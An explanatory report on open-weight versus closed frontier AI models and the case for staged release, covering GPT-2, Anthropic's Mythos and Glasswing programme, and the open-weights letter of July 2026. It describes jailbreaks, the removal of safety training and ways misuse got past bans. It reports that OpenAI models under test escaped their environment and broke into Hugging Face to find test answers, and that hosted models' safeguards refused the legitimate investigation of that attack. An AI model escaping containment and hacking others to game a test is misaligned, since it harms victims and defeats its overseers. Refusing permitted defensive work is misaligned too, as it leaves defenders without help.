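# Frontier AI models released without safeguards, and the case for staged release

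## Model weights, safeguards and the ways a model can be released

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models give the public different degrees of access to them. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI run their most capable models on servers they control and sell access. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish models that anyone can download, run and alter. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to respond, especially for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Some favour staged release, in which a developer gives access first to a small group and widens it as evidence, safeguards or defences improve. Others want open release, some would rather prepare society for capabilities they expect to spread anyway, and some hope to slow the spread.

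### What weights are, and who runs them

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the billions of numbers inside it. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the function predicts text well. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, which gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The software for this is easy to get, so anyone with the file of weights and large enough hardware can run the model.

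A closed model stays on machines that its developer owns or rents. Users reach it through a web page or their own programs, so every request and answer passes through a point the developer controls. Users can run an open-weight model wherever they like, and its developer doesn't see what happens there. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, likens a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others hand over one that "you just get to take home".

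Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. Developers build refusals into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests during post-training, the phase that follows the initial large training run and shapes the model's behaviour. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Monitoring, identity checks, request limits, account bans and withdrawal (switching a model off or replacing it) are part of the service. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests had come through its own system. Only the refusals necessarily come with the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can often reverse the refusals easily, according to *How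 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### From internal use to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, which also funded the paper. Towards the open end of the gradient, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over its risks. Staged release is listed as one of the six levels, but it is a way of moving along the gradient over time. The other levels, with access for selected partners added as a separate step, compare roughly as follows.

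| Step | What outsiders get | Safeguards the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or a description | All of them, and only staff have access |
| Selected partners | Use of the model through a service, by invitation | All of them, plus the choice of users |
| Public service | Use of the model through a web page or programming interface | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans, withdrawal |
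| Downloadable weights | The weights, usually under a licence | Refusals until a user removes them, and a licence that is hard to enforce |
| Full publication | Weights, training data and code | As for downloadable weights, except that others can also build a similar model with no refusals at all |

When a model is used only internally, outsiders have little chance to misuse it or find its faults. Solaiman's examples are Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher, which only the developers could study. Giving selected partners access relaxes this restriction somewhat. If the developer first checks who the users are and what they want the model for, the arrangement is usually called trusted access. For example, Anthropic has offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson's November 2026 Bloomberg report, *Chinese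 AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Developers can offer a model to the public through a hosted web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. A web page lets users do little more than type prompts and read replies. An API lets researchers do more, and some APIs let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. In both cases the developer can track users, limit how fast they send requests or block them. The developer can also withdraw the service, as Meta did with the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed to risks such as disinformation.

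A developer's control over a model drops sharply once people can download its weights. The developer can ask people to register first, but Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot see them do it. The same problem applies to licences that forbid harmful uses, and to a suggestion by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, that some future weights might go only to verified users. Hardware still limits the use of large models, since ordinary personal computers cannot run them.

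Full publication adds the training data and code, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its GPT-J model. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* uses "open source" only for full publication. Much other reporting uses it for any model with downloadable weights, so a claim about "open-source AI" may refer to either.

The best-known early example of staged release is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI published it in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms with outside partners in the meantime. Stability AI began in a similar way with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version before releasing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A developer that plans a staged release therefore also has to keep the weights secret until it publishes them.

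### Why nobody can recall published weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies still work and their holders can pass them on.

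This permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. According to UK AISI, one benefit is that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that someone has built a product on. Another is that private data never has to leave the user's premises.

The loss of control may not be complete. An article on Tech Policy Press, which argues that the US government's AI risk review should cover open-weight models, disputes that a ban on a dangerous model would be futile. Most users would have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. The article concedes that the same is not true of offshore facilities. Its point is fair for large models and ordinary companies, but the concern is about attackers who already have a copy and the hardware to run it, and a ban would do much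 less to stop them.

### Open weights, missing safeguards and Chinese origin

When a developer releases a model's weights, it by definition gives up control over how the model is used. How much risk follows depends on what the model can do, what its developer left out of the training data, and what people could already do without it. Guillaume Princen, head of international at Anthropic, which sells closed models, has made the broader claim that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", Cybernews reported.

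A closed service can also have weak safeguards if its developer does little filtering or monitoring. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse, work on both closed and open models. Casper and colleagues also note that in several experiments, researchers undid a model's safety training through a fine-tuning API, without downloading the weights.

Developers can still test models carefully when they plan to publish the weights. In December 2026 DeepSeek issued a policy that sorts each new model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) outlines the rules. DeepSeek may publish a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area. A model that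 matches or exceeds that one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can document that the model falls sufficiently far below the company's own red lines. Testers must try candidates for open release without the filters of DeepSeek's service, because downloaders could run them that way. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) adds that, for the middle tier, the company must consider staged release and prefer mitigations that still work after publication.

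These are DeepSeek's promises about its own conduct, and 程 asks how the company will quantify the safety margin. The lowest tier is also weak because its ceiling is the strongest open-weight model from any developer. If another developer carelessly releases a stronger model, DeepSeek may then publish more capable models without the extra steps.

Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so there is a basis for associating open weights with China. But OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish weights, and Chinese companies do not always do so. Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series, Ding and Anderson reported, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3. Tencent says it filtered material on exploit development and penetration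 testing out of the training data for its Hy4 model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the next of his four points, for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this to mean that the Chinese government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

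### The concern as an argument

Most of the evidence in the dispute concerns cyberattack, which has its own vocabulary. Suppose an online shop shows each customer's order on a page whose address ends in the order number. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 sees a stranger's name and home address, because the shop's program doesn't check who is asking. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can abuse. A short script that counts through the numbers and saves every address is an exploit, a working way to abuse the flaw. The line of code that adds the check is the patch, and it protects only the shops that install it. Finding the flaw is the same work for the shop's engineers as for a thief, so a model that is good at it helps both.

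The worry about models without safeguards then runs as follows.

1. Some capability of a frontier model, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, is dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Other developers will reach the same capability within months.
3. At least one of them will release it without effective safeguards.
4. Nobody can undo such a release.

The interval before that release therefore gives defenders a valuable head start. They have the capability while most attackers do not, and they can use the time to find and patch flaws.

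If the first premise is false, defenders have nothing to prepare for. If the second is false, the first developer's own restrictions hold the capability back for years, and no particular month matters much. If the third is false, every later developer keeps its model behind working safeguards, and the interval never ends. The fourth premise, which is the easiest to overlook, is that a harmful release cannot be recalled. If it could be, society could wait to see the damage and then correct it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and preparing early would be much less useful.

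On the second premise, UK AISI found in its cyber tests that leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Even a conscientious developer satisfies the third premise if users can strip out its model's refusals. The premise also requires only one such developer, so it becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each of five developers independently has a 20 per cent chance of making such a release, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 89 per cent. Real developers do not act independently, and the more their decisions are correlated, the lower these figures are for the same individual odds. In autumn 2026, for example, several Chinese companies reduced their models' offensive skills within a few weeks of one another, after warnings from their government.

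Supporters of staged release accept all four premises. They need a fifth as well, that defenders will actually use the time.

Supporters of open release mostly dispute the first. They focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow, and they think it is small or outweighed by the help to defenders. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects the idea that open-weight models are inherently dangerous. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, took a milder position in a July 2026 letter. They granted "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it gains from wide use of open models.

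People who want to prepare society mostly assume the second, third and fourth premises are true. They question whether the danger in the first is constant, since a model that finds flaws does less harm where people have already repaired them. The closed developers also support some of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a US government call to upgrade encryption standards, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

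Advocates of slowing the spread dispute the apparent inevitability of the second premise. Months could become years if rivals had fewer advanced chips, or found it harder to steal weights or to copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs (distillation). Some also want laws forbidding certain releases, which would counter the third premise. The advocates agree with supporters of staged release on the fourth premise. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

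## The case for staged release

Supporters of staged release expect it to give defenders a head start and to let developers notice and stop misuse while a model stays on their servers. When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and one with 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to abusers. It used what it learned from each release to decide about the next.

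OpenAI wanted to know who might misuse the model, whether people and software could recognise its text, and what biases it had. It worked with four outside partners. Cornell University studied how easily disinformation from language models fools readers, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical tests could detect GPT-2's text. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could use the model. In May OpenAI published sample texts from all four sizes of the model, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train detectors before those two were released.

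Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public forums. It saw some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign of anyone building the tools to carry it out. It cautioned that it could not observe well-resourced groups, such as those working for states, by monitoring forums.

Others built similar models before OpenAI had finished its staged release of GPT-2. In August 2019 a group at Brown University published one, partly to show that outsiders could build it. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce its results. It had also struggled to find out how far other groups had got, so it had planned the stages without knowing how soon others would catch up.

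It is hard to tell from GPT-2 whether staging prevents harm, because OpenAI found almost no attempts to misuse the sizes it had already released. The episode is more informative about how long a restriction can last, since about six months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the Brown model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic used staged release for a capability with more serious consequences. It gave its full model to a few users, instead of first giving everyone a weaker one as OpenAI had. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, can find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits for them without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). A programme called Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to the model so they can search important software for flaws. The first partners, about 50 in all, included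 Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on two simulated networks, each requiring an attacker to complete a long chain of steps, and it was the first model to get through both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that it succeeded on one network in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed. Anthropic gives the example of a now-patched flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

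Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) treats the matter as urgent because the company expected many competitors to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It warned that they could release these models without safeguards against misuse. The argument holds even if attackers eventually get the capability, and a commentary on Lawfare calls keeping it from them for good "an unwinnable battle". Anthropic sells closed models, so the warning also serves its commercial interests.

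By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic published only examples and totals, because details would help attackers before users had installed the patches. This is a normal precaution, but it means outsiders can't check the total. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic expects people simply to trust it.

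### From reported flaws to patches

More is public about open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic's own staff then checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

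Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admitted that handling the flaws is a problem, because people have to reproduce each one, judge it, report it and write a fix, and several maintainers said they were short of time. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

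The extra months made little difference. As of 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 projects, of which 629, or about 12 per cent, had been patched. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported only 217 fixes. That figure comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which Patrick Garrity counted the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and the ledger is probably incomplete. Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVEs) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even Anthropic's figure of 629 means that maintainers had yet to patch almost nine in ten of the flaws it had reported.

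Some of those flaws matter less than Anthropic first suggested. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the same findings. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two classes, and the maintainers put only 51.3 per cent there. More worryingly, the number of duplicates, flaws that someone else had also found, rose from 2 in September to more than 1,650 in November. If other researchers can find the same flaws, some attackers probably can too, and each month that a report waits in a queue shortens the head start.

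Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using a weaker, publicly available model. So defenders do use the time when the people who find a flaw can also fix it. This is a reason to choose early users who maintain important software and have staff to spare, but doing so excludes volunteer projects.

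### Wider access under safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

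Anthropic needed a version it could sell to everyone. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did. Within three weeks it had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use, and then suspended it worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access (South China Morning Post, *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, 2026). Because the release came so soon after the statement, it is hard for outsiders to judge how demanding Anthropic's condition for general release had been.

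Safeguards on a public model also get in the way of legitimate work. A security tester and an attacker may ask for the same exploit, and a filter that stops the attacker will often stop the tester too. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. OpenAI offers a separate model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and made it more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme, like Glasswing, supports the search for vulnerabilities.

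OpenAI separated public from trusted access more sharply with GPT-6 Astra, limiting some abilities of an otherwise public model to trusted users. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, one above "High" in its safety framework. The company began the rollout two days later with a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios that month, OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised wider access with looser safeguards through Daybreak.

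These checks have no planned end. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with Z.ai's temporary approach of withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing them.

Someone also has to choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to do this. The board could pick a wider range of testers, who could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose early users themselves, and supporters of open release object to private companies having that much control.

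### Detecting and stopping misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had banned scientists over possible biological weapons work. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes one case, in which an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute.

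Anthropic banned the accounts and shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. It doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and it acknowledged in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that the same knowledge can be used to develop a vaccine. Because single requests are so ambiguous, it helps to have a record of many. In another case, a researcher working on bird flu had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which gave investigators far more information than one question would have. Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts of possible concern within 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company argues that by reviewing this activity, AI providers can see threats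 that governments cannot.

Bans have limits, however. One of the operators later regained access. When Claude refused a request, users could also take it to a more permissive model. The bird flu researcher could not get past the filters on Anthropic's more capable models but did the work with weaker ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a separate case in which criminals used a customer's stolen access key for about three weeks, so checking the customer's identity would not have stopped them. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group, but its safeguards worked less well when the group split the task into smaller pieces.

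The same document describes how a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million mobile phone SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which cut off further help with the engineering. But the finished system uses a language model installed on the operator's own premises, outside its developer's control, so the ban had no effect on it.

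Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos or Fable models. It credits the models' safeguards with making harmful cyber work much harder. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Fable 5 had been out for only a few months, Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos Preview, and a company can only report the misuse it notices. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, goes further and calls for restricting AI tools with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers.

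### How much a head start is worth

The protection a delay gives depends on how quickly patches reach the computers that need them. The following calculation is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws on the first day, and patches then reach users at a constant rate, so that in every month the same fraction of the still exposed systems becomes safe. If the mean delay is d months, the share still exposed after a lag of L months is

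exp(−L/d)

We take L to be 4.7 months, the time from the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April to about 28 August. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ran out around then, going by the announcement in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This choice treats the two models as comparable, which is open to dispute.

| Mean delay d | Share still exposed after 4.7 months | Lag needed to bring the share down to 10% |
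|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10% | 4.6 months |
| 6 months | 46% | 13.8 months |
| 12 months | 68% | 27.6 months |

The share of systems protected depends only on the ratio of the lag, L, to the mean patching delay, d, so halving d protects as many systems as doubling L. A developer that restricts its model has little influence on L, because the lag ends when a competitor publishes, but defenders can shorten d. Delays also vary widely around that mean. If half of all systems have a mean delay of 2 months and the other half 12, about 39 per cent remain exposed after 4.7 months, and almost nine in ten of those are in the slower half.

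Nobody seems to have measured d for the Glasswing flaws. Anthropic says patching a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks on average, but that excludes installation, which the company says often takes a long time. The average probably also leaves out flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, which would make it too low. In November, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects still had no known patch, so users had nothing to install.

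The formula is optimistic in other ways too. It covers only flaws that defenders have found. If they find half of those that an attacker's model will later find, the exposed share is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.10), or 55 per cent, even with a mean delay of 2 months. Programmers keep adding new flaws, including in patches, and some systems never receive updates. Attackers also learn from each patch where the flaw was and race to exploit it on unpatched computers, as Anthropic saw criminals do with Claude's help.

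However, the calculation treats every exposed system as equally important. Anthropic intended to choose early partners whose failure would hurt the most people. If it did, a modest reduction in the share of systems exposed could prevent a larger share of the harm.

### Whether Mythos was overrated

This effort would be disproportionate if Mythos Preview were not unusually capable. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

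Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and assessed two skills separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which mainly measures how well models write exploits, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, the two models had seemed tied because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

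It could not establish a similar leap in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Glasswing had brought a surge of spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The security company AISLE, which sells a competing product, claimed that even small open models recognised several of Anthropic's showcase examples. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms overall, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by exploiting it.

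These results support Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview more than its decision to give selected defenders special access. The model was clearly ahead at producing working exploits, which attackers need but defenders can often do without when repairing a flaw. If public models could already find most of the flaws, many defenders needed money and staff more than they needed Mythos. Anthropic itself says that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

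The uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is evidence against the idea that a model of that strength must be limited to 50 partners, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of releasing one without safeguards. GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, and the company offers a more permissive version separately for security work, which suggests that ordinary users face tighter limits. VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if a programme got the flaws fixed before attackers learned of them.

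### Delay without a stated use or end date

Solaiman describes the interval between release stages as time for investments that reduce risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. She found no standard length for it, and noted that substantial research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Without those investments, people are as exposed at the end of the delay as at the start, and legitimate users have gone without the model in the meantime.

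Anthropic said what the time was for, and it made general release depend on better safeguards. But it announced no date for that release and no target for the share of flaws that maintainers should have patched before it. A target would have made the shortfall obvious, because between early September and early November Anthropic's count of findings grew by nearly 12,000 while the fixes in its ledger rose from 202 to 217.

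A fixed end date for a staged release would be hard to defend, since a developer rarely knows when a competitor will release a comparable model. OpenAI faced this difficulty in 2019 and let evidence of misuse influence its timing. Conditions are therefore more sensible than dates, but outsiders can hold a developer to them only if it says in advance what it will measure and then publishes the results.

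Anthropic has since tried to shift its effort from finding flaws to fixing them. It works with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers sort through bug reports, and in June it was discussing with others how to review and patch more open-source code. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can opt into. VulnCheck objects that the scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers, who are already short of time. The curl project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about its software as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. A longer delay would do little for projects in that position unless they also got people to check the reports and write the patches.

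## The case for open release

Under staged release, most organisations must wait for a company to invite them before they can use its most capable model, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Supporters of open release want developers to publish the weights of their models, including very capable ones, so that anyone can use, study and adapt them without approval.

### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter about open-weight models, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). US officials were considering curbs on Chinese models at the time. Huang became the letter's best-known advocate, although Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it.

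Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on open weights without training a model themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. Its signatories expect more competition in models, chips and cloud services, and they want customers to control their own data and avoid being tied to one supplier. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create security risks, because each would be a single point of failure and could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

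The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is hard to reconcile with their concession, because by the time someone demonstrates a harm, the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. They also defend distillation as a routine technique but accept targeted action against unlawful copying of closed models.

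Twenty-five companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined. PPC Land's report on Anthropic's reply of 27 July put the number of signatories at 77. Willison counted 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day.

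Many signatories besides Nvidia stand to gain. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that companies such as Replit build their services on other developers' models and want them cheap. She suggests that OpenAI may worry that the government will dictate which models companies can offer. The long list of signatories therefore shows broad commercial support but is poor evidence for the claims about security.

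In Anthropic's reply to the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of it, including its points about access and customer control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as a likely counterexample.

### Tools for defenders

The incident that supporters cite most began a few weeks before the letter, when an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

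Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News named Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. None of the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, left the company's systems.

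Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, said in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, saw the incident as a reason to stop limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

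The incident is good evidence that defenders need a model that will not refuse them in an emergency, but weaker evidence that they need one as strong as the attacker's. Hugging Face contained the attack even though GLM-5.2 was reportedly on a par with GPT-5.5, while the attacking models included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

Trusted access could also have solved much of the problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident. If a provider had approved the security team beforehand, its safeguards might not have blocked the investigation. But the team would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company, and could unknowingly have sent them to the company whose models were attacking Hugging Face. Providers can also suspend an account at a bad moment, and small organisations may never get through the vetting.

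Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. They can do this with weights that are already public, so the advice supports publishing stronger models only if attacks become too sophisticated for the models already available to analyse.

### Inspection and repair

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes what outside researchers gain from access to a model's weights. They can study its internal calculations, which an API normally hides, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire their models. They can also do work that a provider's filters would block, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusive behaviour. The paper's 25 authors include academics as well as staff of Hugging Face, Meta and other organisations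 that publish or host open models.

Researchers use this freedom heavily. NDTV's opinion article *The Great AI Rift* cites an August study which found that 44 per cent of the year's papers relying on a single model family used open models. However, tracing the source of a bias requires the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

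A published model is harder to fix than the comparison with open-source software suggests. The owner of a web server has good reason to patch a flaw that endangers them. But if researchers find that a published model will help plan attacks, and they train a safer version, honest users may switch while anyone who wants help with an attack will keep the old copy. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before a release. Inspecting a model after publication can still help developers improve the next one.

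### Privacy, cost and independence

A hospital or bank can train an open-weight model further on confidential records because the data stays on its own premises. It may also save a lot of money. Cybernews reported that the digital bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. According to Mozilla, which signed the letter, the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used capability index and cost 60 per cent as much.

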